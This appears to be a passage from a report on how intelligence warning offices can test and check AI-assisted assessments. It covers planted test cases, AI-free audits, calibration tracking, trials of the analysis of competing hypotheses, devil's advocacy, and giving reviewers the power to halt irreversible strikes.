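Some planted cases should be harmless. The airport data recorded only whether screeners found the threats, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. A warning office that planted only attacks would likewise reward analysts for raising alarms. The office also has to keep planted cases out of live warning systems. In November 1979 a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens. Software should block every planted report from leaving the office and delete it from the database before engineers use those records to train models.

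### Working some cases without AI

Planted cases test only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, an office can have software randomly select a share of real cases, perhaps 5%, before anyone sees the model's output. Analysts work these cases from the original reports, without AI, while the model processes the same material in the background. The office then compares the two sets of answers. On live warnings, a second team should see the model's output immediately so that the test doesn't delay a real alarm.

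This is the best way to detect errors of omission, as long as the software draws from all incoming material and not just the model's alarms. It also shows whether analysts can still do the work unaided and provides a continuing baseline for joint errors, like the 36 cases in the earlier example.

The main weakness of this method is that it takes many cases. The model in the earlier warning example missed ten attacks among the 9,415 situations it did not flag. A random sample would have to cover about 26% of those situations, or about 2,400, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The analyst who received a missed attack would also have to recognise it.

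Regular users may have absorbed the model's errors, so the sample should include some work by people who have never used it. If the two groups make different errors on the same cases, the model may have changed how the regular users think.

### Tracking confidence, sources and near misses

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance will occur. An office can store every probability, group similar ones once the outcomes are known, and each quarter compare each group with how often its events occurred. It should do this separately for the model, the analyst's first judgement, her final judgement, and the cases where analyst and model agreed. If they both gave 200 events a 90% chance and only 150 occurred, their agreement was making the office overconfident.

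Calibration estimates from small groups of forecasts are rough. With 25 forecasts of 80%, a perfectly calibrated analyst could easily see anywhere from 64% to 96% of the events happen. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If an attack follows 1% of situations, a model that gives every situation a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the dangerous ones. Shi and colleagues found that improving a model's calibration did not necessarily make it better at identifying its own errors. Between a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet, the model's stated confidence favoured the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shi and colleagues also tried many rules that used confidence to choose between the human and the AI answer. Even the best rule in each setting did slightly worse, on average, than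 always using the human or always using the AI, whichever was more accurate.

An office can measure calibration only once outcomes are known, but it can see changes in sources and topics immediately. It can record each report's topic, original sources and model version, along with the age of the database entries behind it, and compare each month with a baseline period. Counting sources overstates their variety if one supplies most of the material. A better measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the reports. Ten sources with equal shares score 10. The four sources on Iraq's mobile weapons plants score only about 1.1, because Curveball supplied nearly all the reports.

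This kind of monitoring can show that the evidence is narrowing, but not whether the narrowing is a mistake. Reports about armour may increase because the office has fallen into a loop or because the enemy is moving tanks. To tell which, the office also needs a record of where it directed its satellites and patrols. The analysts in the Iraq case had no such record.

Near misses are errors that somebody catches before they do harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log each defect in AI-generated work, how serious it was, what review the work had received and how much AI helped with that review. The log would also record whether someone found the defect during review, after review but before use, or after use. The false report about the ship would count as found after review but before use. The number of near misses is hard to interpret, because a fall could mean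 fewer errors or less willingness to report them. The share that people find only after review is more informative. If it rises from 20% to 50%, reviewers are probably letting more errors through.

An organisation can also use two reviewers to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose they check the same reports separately, one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so both reviewers missed about five. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher, so the estimate is least reliable in offices where shared errors are the biggest problem.

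### How many clean trials are enough?

If an office plants 60 test cases and its staff and model catch every one, the results still don't rule out, with 95% confidence, a joint failure rate of just under 5%. If the true rate of joint failure is p, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

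| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Sixty trials without a joint failure show only that the joint failure rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and one joint failure in those 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. Two independent checks that each fail 1% of the time should both fail in only 0.01% of cases, but confirming a rate that low directly would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure.

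The office can test this more easily by collecting 300 cases that the model gets wrong and counting how many the analyst catches. If she catches all of them, she probably misses fewer than 1% of the model's errors. Since the model errs in 1% of cases, the two would then fail together in fewer than 0.01% of cases. This works only if the 300 cases resemble the mistakes the model makes in real work.

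Auditors find more errors for the same effort when they choose suspicious cases instead of random ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) allows both methods, and notes that signs of risk become more important for early detection as failures become rarer. But results from suspicious cases cannot show how often ordinary cases fail, so an office should keep the two sets of results separate.

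Warnings of major attacks are the hardest to test, because a country may face only one real attack in decades. Simulation can supply hundreds of cases. It also lets the office change one thing at a time, such as giving half the teams a biased model, to test whether human and machine errors add to each other. But a simulation includes only the kinds of attack its designers imagined. Suppose a team passes 300 simulated attacks without a failure, but one real attack in ten is of a new kind that the team would miss half the time. Its true failure rate is then at least 5%, although the trials seemed to put it below 1%.

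Repeating a scenario adds little information. If the 300 trials are ten scenarios run 30 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 19 independent trials. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as about 16%, rather than 1%. People may also be more alert in an exercise than on a quiet night, much as screeners did better on planted threats than on real ones. Simulation is better at showing that a team fails under certain conditions than at proving that it is safe.

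### Learning the wrong lesson from an outcome

When a real outcome does arrive, people may blame the wrong part of the system. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval combat game. Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes and decided every minute how many should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Each player played six games and saw their final score at the end of each one.

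The result depended mainly on when players defended. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send them immediately and together. The timing of attacks mattered less. Players who had attacked early mostly kept their timing after a good game. After a bad one, they often switched to attacking late but left their defence as it was. They had corrected the part of the plan that the attack adviser dealt with, although their defence was hurting their results more.

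Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so held aircraft back. This is plausible, but they have not yet analysed what players said about their reasons. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games and did not prove that it was the best possible. The experiment had no group that received immediate feedback, so it cannot show that the delay caused the mistake. The difficulty also changed between games, so some players may have been adapting to a different opponent.

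The study is still a useful caution for warning offices, where feedback comes much later and more people and machines contribute to each judgement. After the strike on Minab, critics blamed AI before the public knew about the analyst's 2019 remark. Investigators who start from the outcome and ask who was responsible tend to blame whatever is most visible.

A better method is to use stage-by-stage records to rerun the case with one change each time, such as correcting a database entry, removing the model score, or using a reviewer who sees the image. If correcting the entry prevents the false warning and removing the score does not, retraining the model would be the wrong remedy. In a compounding failure, several changes might each have prevented the error, and the office can then choose the cheapest or most dependable. It should also examine a random sample of successes, since they can hide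 the same weaknesses as failures and the players changed little after winning.

### Warning signs

Few offices will have enough known outcomes to calculate joint failure rates every month. Between full tests, they can watch for changes that often occur when a check has weakened. The thresholds below are illustrative, and no study has established them. Each office would need to set its own, using data from a period when it had reason to think its checks were working.

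| Warning sign | Illustrative threshold | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rising agreement without rising accuracy | Agreement between analysts and the model rises by five percentage points from one quarter to the next, while accuracy on planted cases is flat or falling | The quarter's real cases were easier |
| Falling review time | The median review takes a third less time than in the baseline period, or less time than it takes to open the original sources | Reports are shorter, or the software is faster |
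| Fewer original sources per report | The effective number of sources falls by a quarter, or below two in a report that recommends an alert | One source is much better placed than the others |

In an office with 400 cases a quarter and agreement of about 85%, chance alone would seldom raise agreement by five points. Accuracy is harder to track. With 100 planted cases a quarter, the office could not tell a five-point fall from chance, so accuracy that looks flat is weak reassurance.

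The signs will also raise false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary quarter, and they are independent, at least one will appear in 46% of ordinary years. If managers punished staff when a sign appeared, the figures would soon look better but be less reliable, because a reviewer who knows that the software times him can leave the file open while he does something else. A more sensible response is to double the number of planted and AI-free cases for the next month, and to include some in which the model is wrong.

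## How can a single assessment be checked before anyone acts on it?

Extra test cases can show an office over several months where its checks are weak, but they cannot show whether the report on a commander's desk tonight is right. If someone may act on it within hours, staff have to check that one report. A sensible order is:

1. Trace each key claim to its original source.
2. Merge claims that have a common origin.
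3. Mark which steps an AI model performed.
4. Have someone who has not seen the conclusion rework the decisive step from the raw evidence.
5. Write down what would show the assessment to be wrong, and look for it.
6. Match the depth of checking to how hard the action would be to undo.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, but apparently never the whole sequence. One of the best-known techniques for the fifth step has done poorly in trials.

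### Five confirmations from two sources

In a hypothetical case, a commander receives a report at 2 p.m. that an enemy unit has moved missiles into a warehouse in a port town and will launch them before dawn. The report lists five confirmations, and staff propose bombing the warehouse at 8 p.m.

A key claim is one that would change the decision if it were false. This assessment has three: that the cargo is missiles, that it is in the warehouse, and that the launch is imminent. A reviewer opens the documents behind each confirmation of these claims.

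| Apparent confirmation | What the reviewer finds | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| An informant reported missiles | He saw lorries with long covered loads, and a guard told him they were missiles | Informant |
| A foreign service reported the same delivery | The same informant talks to both services | Informant |
| A local news site mentioned missiles | The journalist was quoting an official of the foreign service | Informant |
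| An image model labelled the vehicles "missile transporters" | It used one satellite image of the yard | Satellite image |
| A language model found "launch preparations" | It had read the image label and the informant's report | Both of the above |

The five confirmations come from one informant and one image. Suppose missiles are present in 2% of comparable cases, and each confirmation is five times as likely when they are present as when they are absent. Five independent confirmations would raise the probability to 98%, but two would raise it only to 34%.

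Agencies hide their informants' identities, which can make it difficult to trace reports to their sources. They can still give each informant a permanent code number, so a reviewer can see that two reports came from the same person without learning who he is. A foreign service will use a different number for the same informant, so someone with access to both lists has to compare them.

The reviewer also finds that the informant said the launch would come "soon", and that the language model changed this to "before dawn" when it drafted the report. The National Academies envisaged systems that would find evidence, help to form hypotheses and prepare a draft for the analyst to review, so a model's work could enter a report at any stage. The reviewer traces the change through a record of what the model read and wrote at each step. Without the deadline, the staff lose their main reason for hurrying.

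### Reworking the decisive step

The decision to strike depends mainly on what the lorries were carrying. A second image interpreter therefore receives the original picture without the model's label, the informant's story or the proposal to bomb the warehouse. The reviewer asks her what the lorries are carrying, because asking whether they are missile transporters would reveal the conclusion. She answers that the loads could be missiles or industrial pipes. If her answer means the image is only 1.5 times as likely with missiles present as without them, the probability of missiles falls from 34% to 13%.

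*Analysis by Team* (Britovšek, 2023) notes that people often fail to recognise their own mistakes but can identify other people's, so it is useful to have a second person check an assessment. That advantage shrinks if the second person knows the first person's answer. In 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Colleagues who knew about the match confirmed it, but Spanish police later traced the print to another man.

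Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used that case in a 2006 experiment. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in past work, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that knowing someone else's conclusion can change an expert's reading of the same evidence.

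Blind reworking hides some context that would be useful. For example, an interpreter who knows the length of the enemy's missiles can measure the loads against it. The reviewer can record the interpreter's first answer, then give her the relevant facts and record any change.

### Looking for evidence against the assessment

Next, the reviewer writes down what else satellite images should show if the warehouse holds missiles ready for launch, such as fuel lorries, armed guards and a closed road. Suppose these signs are visible at 80% of real launch sites and 10% of ordinary warehouses. If a new image shows them, the probability rises from 13% to 55%; if not, it falls to about 3%.

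The reviewer has to write the list before the image arrives. Otherwise, someone who believes the missiles are there can explain an empty yard as good concealment, much as analysts did when inspectors found no weapons in Iraq.

Intelligence agencies have a formal technique for checking an assessment, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer designed. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. They rate how consistent each item is with each explanation and remove items that do not help them choose between explanations. They then prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in its favour.

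That rule can give strange results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four items of evidence strongly support the first explanation and one strongly contradicts it. For the second explanation, one item is weakly in favour, one is weakly against and three are neutral. An analyst using ACH would prefer the second explanation because the evidence against it is weaker, even though it has almost no support.

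### How ACH performed in trials

The best-known trial involved 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem in their own way. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written reasoning, and Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities they gave.

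The analysts had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave the most likely tribe a probability of 46%, assuming the characteristics were independent of one another within each tribe.

| | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
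| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

ACH made almost no difference to how many analysts found the right answer. Analysts who did not use it had a lower average error, but that gap could easily be chance. The difference in the use of base rates is much less likely to be chance, and it matters for warning because the event is usually rare. ACH helped analysts recognise which evidence was useful, but those who were better at this were no more accurate.

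Analysts in the ACH group also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as it requires, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, which is probably how most agencies would use it in a hurry.

Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. Defenders of ACH could reply that its main value is making analysts think of alternatives. The trial could not test that benefit because the problem supplied all four alternatives. But the trial does give good reason not to treat a completed ACH table as evidence that an assessment is accurate.

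Later work has not strengthened the case for ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH on 227 people using evidence of varying reliability and found that it did not make their probabilities more consistent. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* describes a trial with 191 law students. Those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

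The same 2024 paper tested the layout of the table on 161 university staff and students. With explanations in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose the answer that supporting evidence alone would favour. With explanations in rows, 39% did. In the paper's second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets showed no confirmation bias on such tasks, so ACH may often be correcting a bias that the analyst does not have.

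Agencies still rely heavily on structured analytic techniques. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that US agencies strongly promoted these techniques but had made little effort to find out whether they worked. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting methods to the established techniques without replacing them.

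Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Part of this gain came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, since giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of only 13.5 points. But averaging also ranked the tribes' probabilities more accurately, which it did not do for random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three analysts, so even an office with only an hour could ask three people for separate probabilities.

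### Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes the argument. A red team examines a problem from the enemy's side or tries to defeat a plan. According to Britovšek, Stephen Coulthart rated devil's advocacy the best supported of 12 common analytic techniques in a 2017 review. Coulthart also judged ACH effective, which Mandel and colleagues call unwarranted, so his ratings deserve some caution. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

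Israel has the longest experience with a permanent unit of this kind. After the 1973 war, its Military Intelligence set up a control department, also known as Ipcha Mistabra, to challenge assessments. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* gives the agency's slogan as "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action". The United States also started a devil's advocacy programme after that war, and Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes it as largely unknown.

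Four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023, the head of the Israeli unit challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and raised the matter at two intelligence meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering.

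This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that teams assigned to challenge assumptions largely believed Hamas did not want escalation. If the account is accurate, the unit did its job and commanders did not act on its warning. His argument concerned Hamas's motives, and nothing in the published account suggests he predicted a mass invasion on a particular day.

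Giving someone the job of disagreeing can make the disagreement easier to ignore. If that person objects to every assessment, readers learn nothing about which ones are wrong unless an objection includes new evidence or a better argument. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) adds that governments largely failed to carry out the wider reforms recommended after the 1973 war, which would have given other agencies more weight in national assessments. In 2023, people with more authority again overruled those who disagreed.

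An advocate also has to understand the machines behind an assessment. Claver argues in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* that the role's long-term value depends on learning to review complex, data-driven systems. In the warehouse case, an advocate who could question only the reasoning in the final text would probably have missed the change from "soon" to "before dawn".

A premortem is quicker to organise. Before a decision, team members imagine that it has gone badly wrong, and each writes down why. Gary Klein, who developed the method, has cited a 1989 study as showing that people find about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened. But a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered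 confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That would help an overconfident team but could discourage one with a sound plan. Neither study tested whether premortems make intelligence assessments more accurate.

### Making people answer first

Interfaces can also make people think before they see a machine's advice, through designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, though they still sometimes followed it.

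*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and warns that too much interruption can make people perform worse or trust a tool less. Tired staff on a night shift would have good reason to work around such a design.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among participants with a low "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking less. *AI Watchdog* also found no tests of forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations with AI, so the experiments on single decisions do not cover an analyst who questions a chatbot for an hour.

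Even with a single urgent report, an analyst can take the precaution of recording her answer before she sees the model's output and again afterward. This is the same record used to measure her reliance on the model, and it takes only a few minutes, but here she should add her reasons. If she changes her answer, she has to name the evidence that changed it. If her reason is that the model gave a high score, the reviewer can see that and judge whether it is good enough.

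### When a second AI model helps

An office short of time may ask a second model whether the first was right. Suppose two image models each detect 90% of missile loads and each mistake 10% of ordinary loads for missiles. The second model's agreement would multiply the odds of missiles by 9 if their errors were independent, but by only about 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The correlation for three leading language models in an earlier experiment was slightly higher than that.

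Even that small gain disappears if the second model reads the first model's summary instead of the image. It can then check whether the summary is consistent, but it cannot detect that the "missile transporter" might be carrying pipes. This is why the language model's confirmation added nothing to the image label in the warehouse case.

Asking the first model to explain itself is an even weaker check. The explanation comes from the same model and usually the same input, and it may make a mistake sound plausible. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) makes the similar point that an explanation helps if it makes checking the answer easier or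 more worthwhile than trusting it.

A good explanation gives the reviewer something to check. If vehicles are labelled as missile transporters because "the covered load is 11 metres long, measured between these two points", an interpreter can repeat the measurement and compare it with the length of the enemy's missiles. If the missiles are 13 metres long, she can reject the label within minutes. She could check much less if the explanation were only that "the vehicles have the typical shape of missile transporters".

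A second model is most useful for similar work, such as pointing out that "soon" has become "before dawn". A person can confirm the change by opening a document, so the check does not depend on the two models having different weaknesses. A second model can also help if it uses different evidence, such as a radar image that shows the shape beneath the covers. Staff should ask it an open question without showing it the first answer, as they would with a human interpreter.

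### Delay, missed attacks and distrust

Checking takes time, and the enemy may act before it is finished. Let p be the probability that the report is right, d the chance that a check exposes a wrong report, r the chance that it rejects a correct one, and q the chance that a real launch comes during the delay. If S is the harm from a mistaken strike and L the harm from a launch that a strike would have prevented, checking first is better than striking immediately when:

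(1−p) × d × S > p × [q + (1−q) × r] × L

After the reviewer merges the warehouse report's sources, p is 34%. If a three-hour check exposes 80% of wrong reports and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the chance of a launch during those hours (q) is 5%, checking first is better unless the launch would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken strike. If p were 95% and q were 50%, striking immediately would be better unless a mistaken strike would do more than about 13 times as much harm as the launch. These numbers are illustrative, and the law may forbid a strike whatever the formula gives. A false deadline such as "before dawn" is dangerous because it raises q and makes a useful check look too slow.

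Commanders can often avoid the choice by separating the actions. They can move people out of danger immediately while staff check whether to bomb the warehouse.

| Proposed action | How easily it can be undone | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Order another satellite image | Easily | Note the source of the suspicion |
| Raise air-defence readiness or move people to shelter | Mostly, though it costs money and may alarm the enemy | Trace the key claims and merge common sources |
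| Board a ship or close a port | Only partly | Also mark the model's steps, rework the decisive one and look for contrary evidence |
| Bomb a building | Not at all | Complete the whole sequence, with a reviewer who can stop the strike |

Precautions have drawbacks too, as Israel found in the spring of 1973, but spending an unnecessary night in a shelter does far less harm than bombing the wrong building.

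Adding reviewers can make missed attacks more likely. If three people can each block a warning, and each wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, they will block about 27% of correct warnings if their errors are independent. An office should therefore let reviewers delay an irreversible action, such as a strike, but not block a warning. The commander should still receive the report, with the reviewers' doubts attached.

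If an office applies the full sequence to every report, staff will soon sign forms without doing the work. The sequence suits the few reports that could lead to serious harm, and each signature should come with evidence of the work, such as the image the reviewer opened or the source he found. Too much suspicion is also a risk. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites a warning by Welton Chang and Philip Tetlock that techniques meant to counter one bias can push analysts into the opposite one. Reviewers should therefore record what the model got right as well as what it got wrong.

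### What a reviewer needs to stop an action

The plan has to include time for the review. If staff schedule a strike for 8 p.m. and give the reviewer the file at 7:50, he can only approve the strike or cause a crisis. A better rule would make the order invalid until he has recorded his check, which would give anyone who wants a quick strike a reason to send him the file early.

He also needs the raw evidence, including the informant's original words, the satellite image and the model's log, and a way to question the people who handled it. If secrecy rules prevent him from seeing the decisive item, someone with access has to redo that step for him. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship found the error by examining the report more closely, and they could not have found it from the conclusion alone.

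A reviewer who can stop an action is a stronger check than one who can only advise against it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, Berkeley researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, reported in 1987 that even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck could suspend flights immediately if he saw danger, without asking a superior. The navy did not punish him if he was wrong. A warning office could similarly let its reviewer halt irreversible actions for perhaps two hours, after which a senior commander would have to decide in writing whether to proceed. The time limit would keep a mistaken reviewer from blocking a necessary response indefinitely.

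The reviewer needs protection because most of his stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If nine out of ten delayed strikes turn out to have been based on sound intelligence, a manager may see him as an obstacle, even if the tenth would have hit a school. His employer should judge each stop by the evidence he had at the time, and should not let the people whose operations he delays decide his promotion. The reprimand that the Israeli officer received for warning of a Syrian attack in 1973 gave his colleagues a good reason to stay quiet.

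Israel's mistake in October 2023 was a failure to act, so the power to stop an action would not have helped. A reviewer who doubts a reassuring assessment needs the power to order a small check or precaution, such as another satellite pass, a full translation of recordings nobody has had time to study, or one night of extra border guards.
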